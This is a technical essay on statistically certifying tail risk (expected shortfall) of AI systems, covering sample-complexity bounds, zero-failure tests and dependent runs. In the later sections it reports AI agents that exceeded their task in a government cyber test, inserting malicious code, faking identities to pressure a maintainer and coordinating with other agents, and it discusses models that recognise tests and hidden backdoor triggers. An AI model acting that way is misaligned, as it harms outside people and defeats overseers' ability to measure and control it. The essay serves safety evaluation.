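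The second measure can be lower than the first, so it isn't a cautious upper bound. Suppose the first step leads to state A with probability 0.05 and to state B otherwise. A always causes a loss of 1, and B causes one with probability 0.02. The overall probability of a loss is 0.069, so the ES of the total at α = 0.1 is 0.69. The second measure applies ES at every step, which gives 1 in A and 0.2 in B. The worst tenth of first steps is half A and half B, so the second measure is 0.6. A claim about the worst fraction of runs therefore needs the ES of the total.

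*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) recommends the ES of the total when bad outcomes are costly but survivable, as in finance, and ES at every step for systems such as an unmanned helicopter, which must not crash even if a sensor fails at a bad moment. An agent that minimises the ES of the total must keep track of its losses so far, because they affect which risks are still worth taking. With ES at every step, the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

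### How many runs it takes to learn

Research on learning often measures regret instead of counting runs. After each run, regret grows by the gap between the ES of the policy the agent just used and the ES of the best policy. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, studied the ES of the total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an agent with S states and A actions. They proved that for any learning method there is a problem on which its regret after K runs is at least of order

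√(SAK/α)

Dividing the regret by K gives the average gap per run, √(SA/(αK)), which falls to ε when K = SA/(αε²). The number of runs needed therefore grows as 1/α, although the regret grows only as 1/√α. If a method achieves this regret and we pick one of its K policies at random, then on average that policy's ES will be within ε of the best.

The proof compares two options whose failure rates are hard to tell apart. The same difficulty makes the number of runs needed for plain estimation grow in proportion to 1/α, but a learner may face it for every action in every state.

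Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that treats the remaining loss allowance as part of the state and favours actions it has seldom tried. Its regret matches the lower bound, up to logarithms, if the total under every policy has a continuous distribution whose density stays above some positive level. Pass-or-fail harms and most graded scores don't meet this condition. Without it, the proven regret is of order √(SAK)/α, which means SA/(α²ε²) runs. For 100 states, four actions, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds give 4 million runs with the condition and 400 million without it.

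The extra factor comes from the difficulty of locating the tail quantile. If the algorithm has a rough estimate of where the tail starts, the variance of the excess loss is of order α. But if several runs tie at the quantile, the algorithm may never locate it, and the proof has to use the cruder bound of 1 on the variance. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem when the agent takes just one action per run, but did not solve it for longer runs.

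Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found a similar gap between the sufficient and necessary numbers of queries when ES is applied at every step. Their learner, like TIS, can query any action in any state. Runs never end, but each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. They prove that SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) queries are enough, and that the hardest problems need about SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²) when α is small.

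The two bounds scale the same way with the number of states, the number of actions and the accuracy, so they match if α is held fixed. At α = 0.01 they differ by a factor of 100. The dependence on α disappears if α is at least γ. With γ = 0.95, however, that means averaging over at least the worst 95% of outcomes, which is close to the ordinary mean.

### When the critical state is hard to reach

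Without restarts, the learner has to wait until its own runs take it to the states that matter. Du and colleagues study this case for ES at every step, with runs of H steps. Let w be the smallest probability with which any policy visits a state at a given step, leaving out policies that never visit it then. Up to logarithms, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after

min(1/w, 1/α^(H−1)) × H³S²A/(α²ε²)

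runs. With ten steps and α = 0.9, the second term in the minimum is only 2.6. At α = 0.1 it is a billion, so unless some state is even rarer than that, the first term sets the cost. If the rarest state comes up once in 1,000 runs, the learner needs 1,000 times as many runs as the rest of the formula gives.

Du and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this factor in general. Their example is a chain of states with an important choice at the end. If the agent moves one link along the chain with probability 0.2 at each step, and otherwise ends up somewhere better, it reaches a choice five links along in only 1 run in 3,125, so the learner can rarely practise it. But applying ES at every step with α = 0.1 evaluates the policy as if the agent always followed the chain, so the value of the whole policy depends on that choice.

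The table gives the results for small α, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds use different scales for ε, so only their form is comparable:

| Objective and access | Source | Enough | Needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES of the total, full runs | Wang and colleagues | SA/(α²ε²) runs, or SA/(αε²) for continuous totals | SA/(αε²) runs |
| ES at every step, any state on request | Deng and colleagues | SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) queries | SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²) queries |
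| ES at every step, full runs | Du and colleagues | H³S²A/(wα²ε²) runs | H²A/(wαε²) runs |

All three results assume there are few enough states that the agent can visit each one many times, so they apply much better to small simulated problems than to a language-model agent with an open-ended transcript.

### The worst path

As α shrinks towards zero, every bound in the table goes to infinity, but the number of samples actually needed when ES is applied at every step eventually stops growing. Once α is below the probability of the rarest possible transition, the worst fraction α of next states contains only the single worst one, so the objective becomes the largest loss that any possible sequence of steps can cause.

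At that point, exact probabilities no longer matter. The learner only has to identify which transitions can happen, and can then compute the worst path. Deng and colleagues show that this takes on the order of SA/p queries, where p is the probability of the rarest transition, and that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The number of queries doesn't depend on the accuracy ε, because a learner that has seen every transition can compute the exact answer. Suppose there are 100 states and four actions, and each of the 400 state-action pairs has one transition with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Seeing all 400 of those transitions with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 queries per pair, or 36 million in total.

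Without restarts, the chance of seeing a rare transition in a run is the chance of reaching the state and taking the action, times the chance that the transition follows. If the agent reaches a state and takes a certain action there once in 1,000 runs, and that action goes badly wrong once in 10,000 tries, the failure appears about once in 10 million runs. Du and colleagues' bound contains this product. They prove that the total regret stays finite however long the agent learns, but they could not give a rule for when to stop. A learner can't distinguish a transition it hasn't seen yet from one that doesn't exist, unless someone supplies a lower limit on p.

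Such a limit would be useless in practice for a language model that samples from its full vocabulary. Almost any text has some positive probability, so p is extremely small and the worst path can include nearly anything the model could write.

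## Passing or failing a system: what a test of a given size can certify

A regulator or a customer often only needs to know whether ES is below a limit, such as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system causes no harm during the test, showing that ES is below this limit takes fewer runs than estimating it, but still 300,000 for the worst 1 in 10,000. Failing a system can take only a few dozen runs.

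### A test with no failures

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, and all n runs of a test have a loss of 0. Let p be the probability that a run causes any harm. The chance of n harmless runs is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). If p were above 3/n, this chance would be below e^(−3), or about 5%. So p is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Putting t = 0 in the minimisation formula shows that ES is at most E[L]/α. No loss exceeds 1, so E[L] is at most p, and

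ES ≤ p/α ≤ 3/(nα)

To show that ES is at most ε, we therefore need n = 3/(αε) runs without harm. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

The same calculation gives the chance that a test misses a rare failure. For a test of k/p runs, this chance is about e^(−k), which is 37% for 1/p runs, 14% for 2/p and 5% for 3/p.

The table gives the number of runs for a limit of 0.1, with the cost at two assumed prices, ten cents for a short run and ten dollars for a long one:

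| α | Runs with no harm | Cost at $0.10 a run | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | $30 | $3,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | $300 | $30,000 |
| 0.001 | 30,000 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.0001 | 300,000 | $30,000 | $3 million |
| 0.000001 | 30 million | $3 million | $300 million |

At α = 0.0001, estimating an ES of 0.5 to within ±0.1 takes about 1.9 million runs, over six times the number in the table. The gap widens as ε shrinks, because the number of runs grows as 1/ε for certifying a limit of ε and as 1/ε² for estimating ES to within ±ε. Certifying a limit of 0.01 takes 3 million harmless runs, while estimating ES to within ±0.01 takes about 190 million.

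A better analysis of the same runs can't lower these numbers. A test that always passes a harmless system has to pass every sample that contains no harm. A system whose harm has a probability just above αε has an ES just above ε, and it produces such a sample with a probability of about e^(−nαε). Keeping that probability below 5% takes 3/(αε) runs. Importance sampling can require fewer runs for a simulator with known inputs, but only because it draws different runs.

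*Admissibility Alignment* used 200,000 simulated runs. If that many independent runs caused no harm, the ceiling on ES would be 0.015 at α = 0.001 and 0.15 at α = 0.0001. The runs would therefore be enough to certify an ES limit of 0.1 at α = 0.001, but not at α = 0.0001.

### Good systems can fail too

A test that allows no failures often fails systems that meet the limit by a modest margin. In the test of 300,000 runs for an ES of at most 0.1 at α = 0.0001, a system with a true ES of 0.05 has a 5 in a million probability of the harm per run. We therefore expect 1.5 failures, and the system passes only 22% of the time. If the true ES is 0.01, it passes 74% of the time.

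We can allow some failures if we do more runs. Counting every harmful run as a loss of 1, the number of runs that keeps the 95% confidence is:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if ES is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.7 million | 77% |

The assessor has to choose the row before the test. If they run the system 300,000 times, see one failure and then extend the test to 474,000 runs, the system gets two chances to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

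Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. A system with an ES exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. If its developer makes a trivial change after each failure and retests, the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is 51%. The developer may not intend to cheat, and each test looks sound on its own.

### 122 runs of cyber agents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for agents to break into. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to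 press the maintainer to approve it.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 of the runs, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. By subtraction, nine runs of Mythos 5 contained such actions, and the 44 runs of the other five models contained none.

Let a run have a loss of 1 if it includes an unsanctioned action and 0 otherwise, so that ES = min(1, p/α). If we treat the runs as independent, we can calculate a floor and a ceiling for each probability, each with 95% confidence:

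| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Floor and ceiling for p | ES at α = 0.1 | ES at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11% to 34% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.15% to 13% | 0.01 to 1 | 1 |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0 to 6.6% | 0 to 0.66 | 0 to 1 |
| All seven together | 122 | 10 | 4.5% to 14% | 0.45 to 1 | 1 |

Mythos 5 clearly fails the test at α = 0.1, since even the floor for p is above 10%. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is inconclusive. The five other models look better as a group, but a group average doesn't certify any one of them. If the 44 runs were split equally, each model had about nine, and nine harmless runs leave a ceiling of 28% on p. That is above 10%, so the ceiling on ES at α = 0.1 is 1 for each model.

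At α = 0.001, we expect only 0.12 tail runs in 122 runs. The last column still contains some definite values because a pass-or-fail score stops at 1. A single failure in 51 runs or fewer is enough to conclude that p is above 0.001, which makes ES 1. Every run in the worst thousandth then contains an unsanctioned action, but the score doesn't measure how bad those actions are. With a graded score, the ES of Mythos 5 at this level would depend mostly on actions worse than any in the test. For the five other models, the test doesn't narrow the range, which remains 0 to 1. Certifying one of them at a limit of 0.1 would take 30,000 runs without an unsanctioned action.

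The verdict also depends on what counts as harm. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 122 runs. If only real-world harm counts as a loss, every run has a loss of 0, and the ceiling on ES for the seven models together is 0.25 at α = 0.1. With unsanctioned actions as the loss, the estimate for the same runs was 0.82. I think this test should count unsanctioned actions, because harm stayed at zero partly because the maintainer refused to approve the malicious code. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

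### Setting a cutoff, then checking it

The calculations so far assume a fixed system. Many developers can make a system safer by withholding some of its outputs or sending them to a human reviewer, and they need to know how cautious to be. Conformal tail risk control, a method from 2025, sets the level of caution for language models. An automatic grader scores the answers, and the system withholds those that score above a cutoff. People score a separate calibration set of answers, and the method picks a cutoff at which their scores still support the required limit on ES.

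This method still needs many samples when bad answers are rare, because the calibration set has to include enough of them. At α = 0.001 and a limit of 0.1, a fixed cutoff would require 30,000 calibration answers without any harm. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person 500 hours.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) separates the choice of cutoff from the final test. Its framework, READY, splits the cases in half. The developer uses the first half to find the cheapest oversight policy that seems to meet the target, then freezes it and tests it on the second half. A policy qualifies only if a lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. Any later change to the policy requires a new set of cases, which prevents the repeated attempts described above.

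They tried this on 16 agents that answered questions about patients' medical records, with 375 cases in each half. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and cases where that confidence fell below a cutoff went to a clinician. The analysis assumed that clinicians are right 90% of the time. The target was 76% correct with 95% confidence. One agent, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2% but a lower bound of 72.5%, so it did not qualify. The other 15 did, although Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a clinician.

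Choosing the cutoff makes the first half look better than it should, so Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing it. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

The result also depends on the clinicians' accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna would qualify only if they were right at least 89% of the time, just below the assumed 90%. Testing the agent on more cases would not remove that dependence, and READY reports the minimum accuracy so that a hospital can check it.

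READY allows an extra limit on ES for workflows in which some failures are much worse than others. With 375 held-out cases, all harmless, the upper bound on ES would be 0.08 at α = 0.1, 0.8 at α = 0.01 and 1 at α = 0.001. A sample large enough to qualify an agent on its average reliability can therefore be too small to usefully bound the harm from its rare failures.

### Certifying an improvement over the old system

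Sometimes there is no natural limit on ES, but the new system has to beat an existing one. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) work with small programs that allocate computing resources, such as a rule for admitting requests to a graphics processor. Their framework, TAILOR, has a language model write a replacement for an existing rule. It then runs both rules on the same workload and takes the difference in cost, Δ, which is positive when the new rule did worse.

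If the ES of Δ is below zero, the new rule is cheaper on average even over its worst comparisons with the old one. This has two consequences:

- The mean of Δ is never above its ES, so the new rule is also cheaper over all workloads.
- Let the gap of a rule be its cost minus the lowest possible cost. The new gap is the old gap plus Δ, and the ES of a sum is never above the sum of the ES values. So the ES of the new gap is below that of the old one, even though nobody has computed the lowest possible cost.

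When the language model tried to minimise the average difference, its admission rules improved the average by 30% but did worse than the old rule on 7.5% of request streams. Over the worst 5% of comparisons, they were 9% worse. They rejected low-value requests to wait for better ones, which failed when the stream ended early. When the language model instead minimised the ES of the difference at α = 0.05, the average improvement fell to 12%, but the rules were 6% better than the old one even over the worst 5% of comparisons.

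Karimi and colleagues test a finished rule by running it on independent workloads and computing an upper confidence bound on the ES of Δ. They certify the rule if the bound is below zero. At 99% confidence, they certified 24 of 35 rules from separate runs of the method, covering six of seven benchmarks. If each of the 35 rules had at most a 1% chance of being falsely certified, we would expect at most 0.35 false certificates.

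TAILOR also checks whether a certificate is likely to be attainable before it does any of this. The DKW ceiling for bounded losses shows why this check is useful. At α = 0.05 and 99% confidence, the ceiling equals the largest possible loss for any sample of up to about 920 workloads. If the largest possible worsening is as big as the largest possible improvement, the ceiling can't fall below zero with fewer than about 3,700 workloads, however good the new rule is. If the worsening can be nine times as big, at least about 92,000 workloads are needed.

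These methods work at α = 0.05 or with a few hundred cases, where testing is practical, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed to certify a tail of 1 in 10,000.

### Harm that nobody recorded

The no-failure bound applies only if we know the loss of every run. Some runs crash or time out before anyone can score them, and some cause harm that the grader misses. If a grader detects only half of the harmful runs, n runs with no detected harm limit p to 6/n instead of 3/n, which doubles the upper bound on ES.

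AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, and has since begun to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the audit had covered about 40,000 transcripts. Even 40,000 harmless, independent runs of a single system would leave a ceiling of 0.75 at α = 0.0001, and an archive of past evaluations covers many systems and tasks.

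Missing losses cause the most trouble when they are not missing at random. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, studies predictors whose errors we can observe for only some cases. For example, a hospital testing a model that predicts complications within 30 days may have no records for patients who later went elsewhere. In one illustration, the same observed data fit an ES of 0.36 or 0.54, depending on what happened in the hidden cases. If the limit is 0.5, the data can't determine whether the predictor passes, and collecting more data in the same way won't help.

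The missing data can reverse a comparison between two predictors. Suppose we observe outcomes for a quarter of cases, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always answers 0, the other always answers 1, and each wrong answer has a loss of 1. Both are wrong on half of the observed cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first predictor's ES at α = 0.5 is 0.25 and the second's is 1. If every hidden outcome is 1, these values swap.

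To get a usable range, Mansouri limits how much the hidden cases can differ from the observed ones. The odds of an outcome among hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among observed cases with the same characteristics. If half of the observed outcomes are 1 and Γ is 2, the share of 1s among hidden cases is between a third and two thirds. The paper then gives the exact lowest and highest ES that fit the data, plus a margin on each side for the limited sample. More runs shrink the margins but not the range between the two values.

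Lost records may barely change what a test with no failures can certify, or may leave it unable to certify anything. Suppose 1% of 300,000 runs left no usable record, and the rest caused no harm. Without any assumption about the lost runs, all 3,000 could have been harmful, and the ceiling on ES at α = 0.0001 is 1. If the odds of harm among the lost runs are at most ten times the odds among the others, the ceiling is about 0.11, close to the 0.1 for a complete record. The assessor therefore needs a reason to believe the factor of ten. When the harm itself can stop the recording, for example because an agent deletes its own logs, the assessor cannot safely assume any such factor.

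Recovering the records is better. Mansouri ranks the hidden cases by how much of the uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. A case ranks high if its outcome is uncertain and a bad outcome would add a lot to the tail. In experiments with known loan repayments hidden, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% for recovering them at random. An assessor with 3,000 lost runs could similarly start by recovering those in which the agent had the most access.

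### Runs that share a cause

AISI's 122 runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt also led agents to believe they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions are therefore weaker evidence about its general failure rate than nine independent runs would be, and the true range for p is wider than 11% to 34%.

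The follow-up has a simpler kind of dependence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated cyber challenges and ran most models on each of them several times. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
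| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 |

The 500 runs of GPT-5.5 consist of five repeats of 100 scenarios. If the scenario alone determined whether the model attacks, the repeats would add no information, and 100 scenarios without an attack would leave a ceiling on p of 3%, compared with 0.6% if all 500 runs were independent. The 3% ceiling holds for new scenarios of the same kind however the behaviour varies between repeats. It also applies to Opus 5.5, which had three runs per scenario. At α = 0.1, the ceiling on ES is therefore 0.3 for both models. The lower ceilings we would get by counting every run as independent, 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.1 for Opus 5.5, aren't justified.

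In READY, Chatrath and colleagues apply the same rule. They keep repeated runs of one task together, along with cases that share a patient, a customer or a site. If the claim is about new situations, the 300,000 runs in the table of costs must therefore be 300,000 separate situations. Writing that many realistic agent tasks could easily cost more than running them. A language model can write them, but tasks from one template or one generator may all miss the same kinds of failure.

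### When use differs from the test

A certificate can allow for a limited change in inputs. If no kind of run is more than c times as common in use as it was in the test, the ceiling becomes 3c/(nα). If c is 10, certifying a limit that would have taken 300,000 runs takes 3 million.

No such c exists for a kind of run that the test left out.

When Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 did not go through with an attack in the simulated challenges, the main reason in their recorded reasoning was that it was harmful or outside the task. For GPT-5.5, the main reason was a practical obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models held back by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same 3% ceiling in the test, but I would trust that ceiling less for GPT-5.5 in an environment with fewer obstacles.

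### Systems that recognise a test

Applying sampling theory to test results requires assuming that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. That assumption is reasonable for a bridge or a pump, but not for a language model that can distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose a system recognises a share r of test runs and causes no harm in them, but behaves in the remaining runs as it would in use. Only n(1 − r) of the runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the ceiling on ES is 3/(n(1 − r)α). If r is 0.9, 300,000 harmless runs count as 30,000, and the ceiling at α = 0.0001 rises from 0.1 to 1. If the system recognises every test run, adding runs does not lower the ceiling.

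Järviniemi and colleagues looked in the models' reasoning for signs that they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of being in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the fall from 60% to almost zero came from safer models or from models that are better at recognising a test. A certificate for the newer models would rest on low attack rates that may hold only in tests.

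Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so its rate of 32% could be too high for real use. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task.

Reading the model's reasoning gives only a rough estimate of r, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. An assessor can reduce the problem by building tests from real records of use, or by checking a random sample of runs after deployment. Those later runs come from the deployment distribution, but any harm they reveal has already happened.

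### Worst-case and statistical claims

*Pandora's Toolbox* claims that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, cannot prove a system safe in every context. A simple example shows this is true. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains a secret password of 30 random characters. No practical number of tests will include the password, so testers can't tell the model from a safe one by its outputs, even though anyone who has the password can make it fail every time.

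A statistical certificate is a weaker claim, and the example doesn't contradict it. If ordinary users never type the password, a ceiling on ES for ordinary use is still correct. The certificate would be misleading only if someone applied it to users trying to break the model. Those users choose prompts to make it fail, so the frequencies in the test don't apply to them.

Even within its scope, a certificate permits some harm. An ES of at most 0.1 at α = 0.0001 allows one run in 100,000 to have the maximum loss, or up to 100 such runs if people use the system 10 million times. The certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong even if its assumptions hold. These risks may be acceptable for a loss that a company can pay for. They aren't acceptable if one such run would be a catastrophe, in which case the assessor would need a far smaller α and an impractical number of runs.

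For some harms, a barrier outside the system can provide the worst-case guarantee that testing can't, as long as the barrier holds. An agent with no connection to the internet can't attack an outside software project, whatever its prompt contains and whether or not it detects that it is being tested. In response to its incident, AISI is adding tighter network controls to its cyber ranges, and it argues that containment shouldn't depend on whether a model tests its limits.
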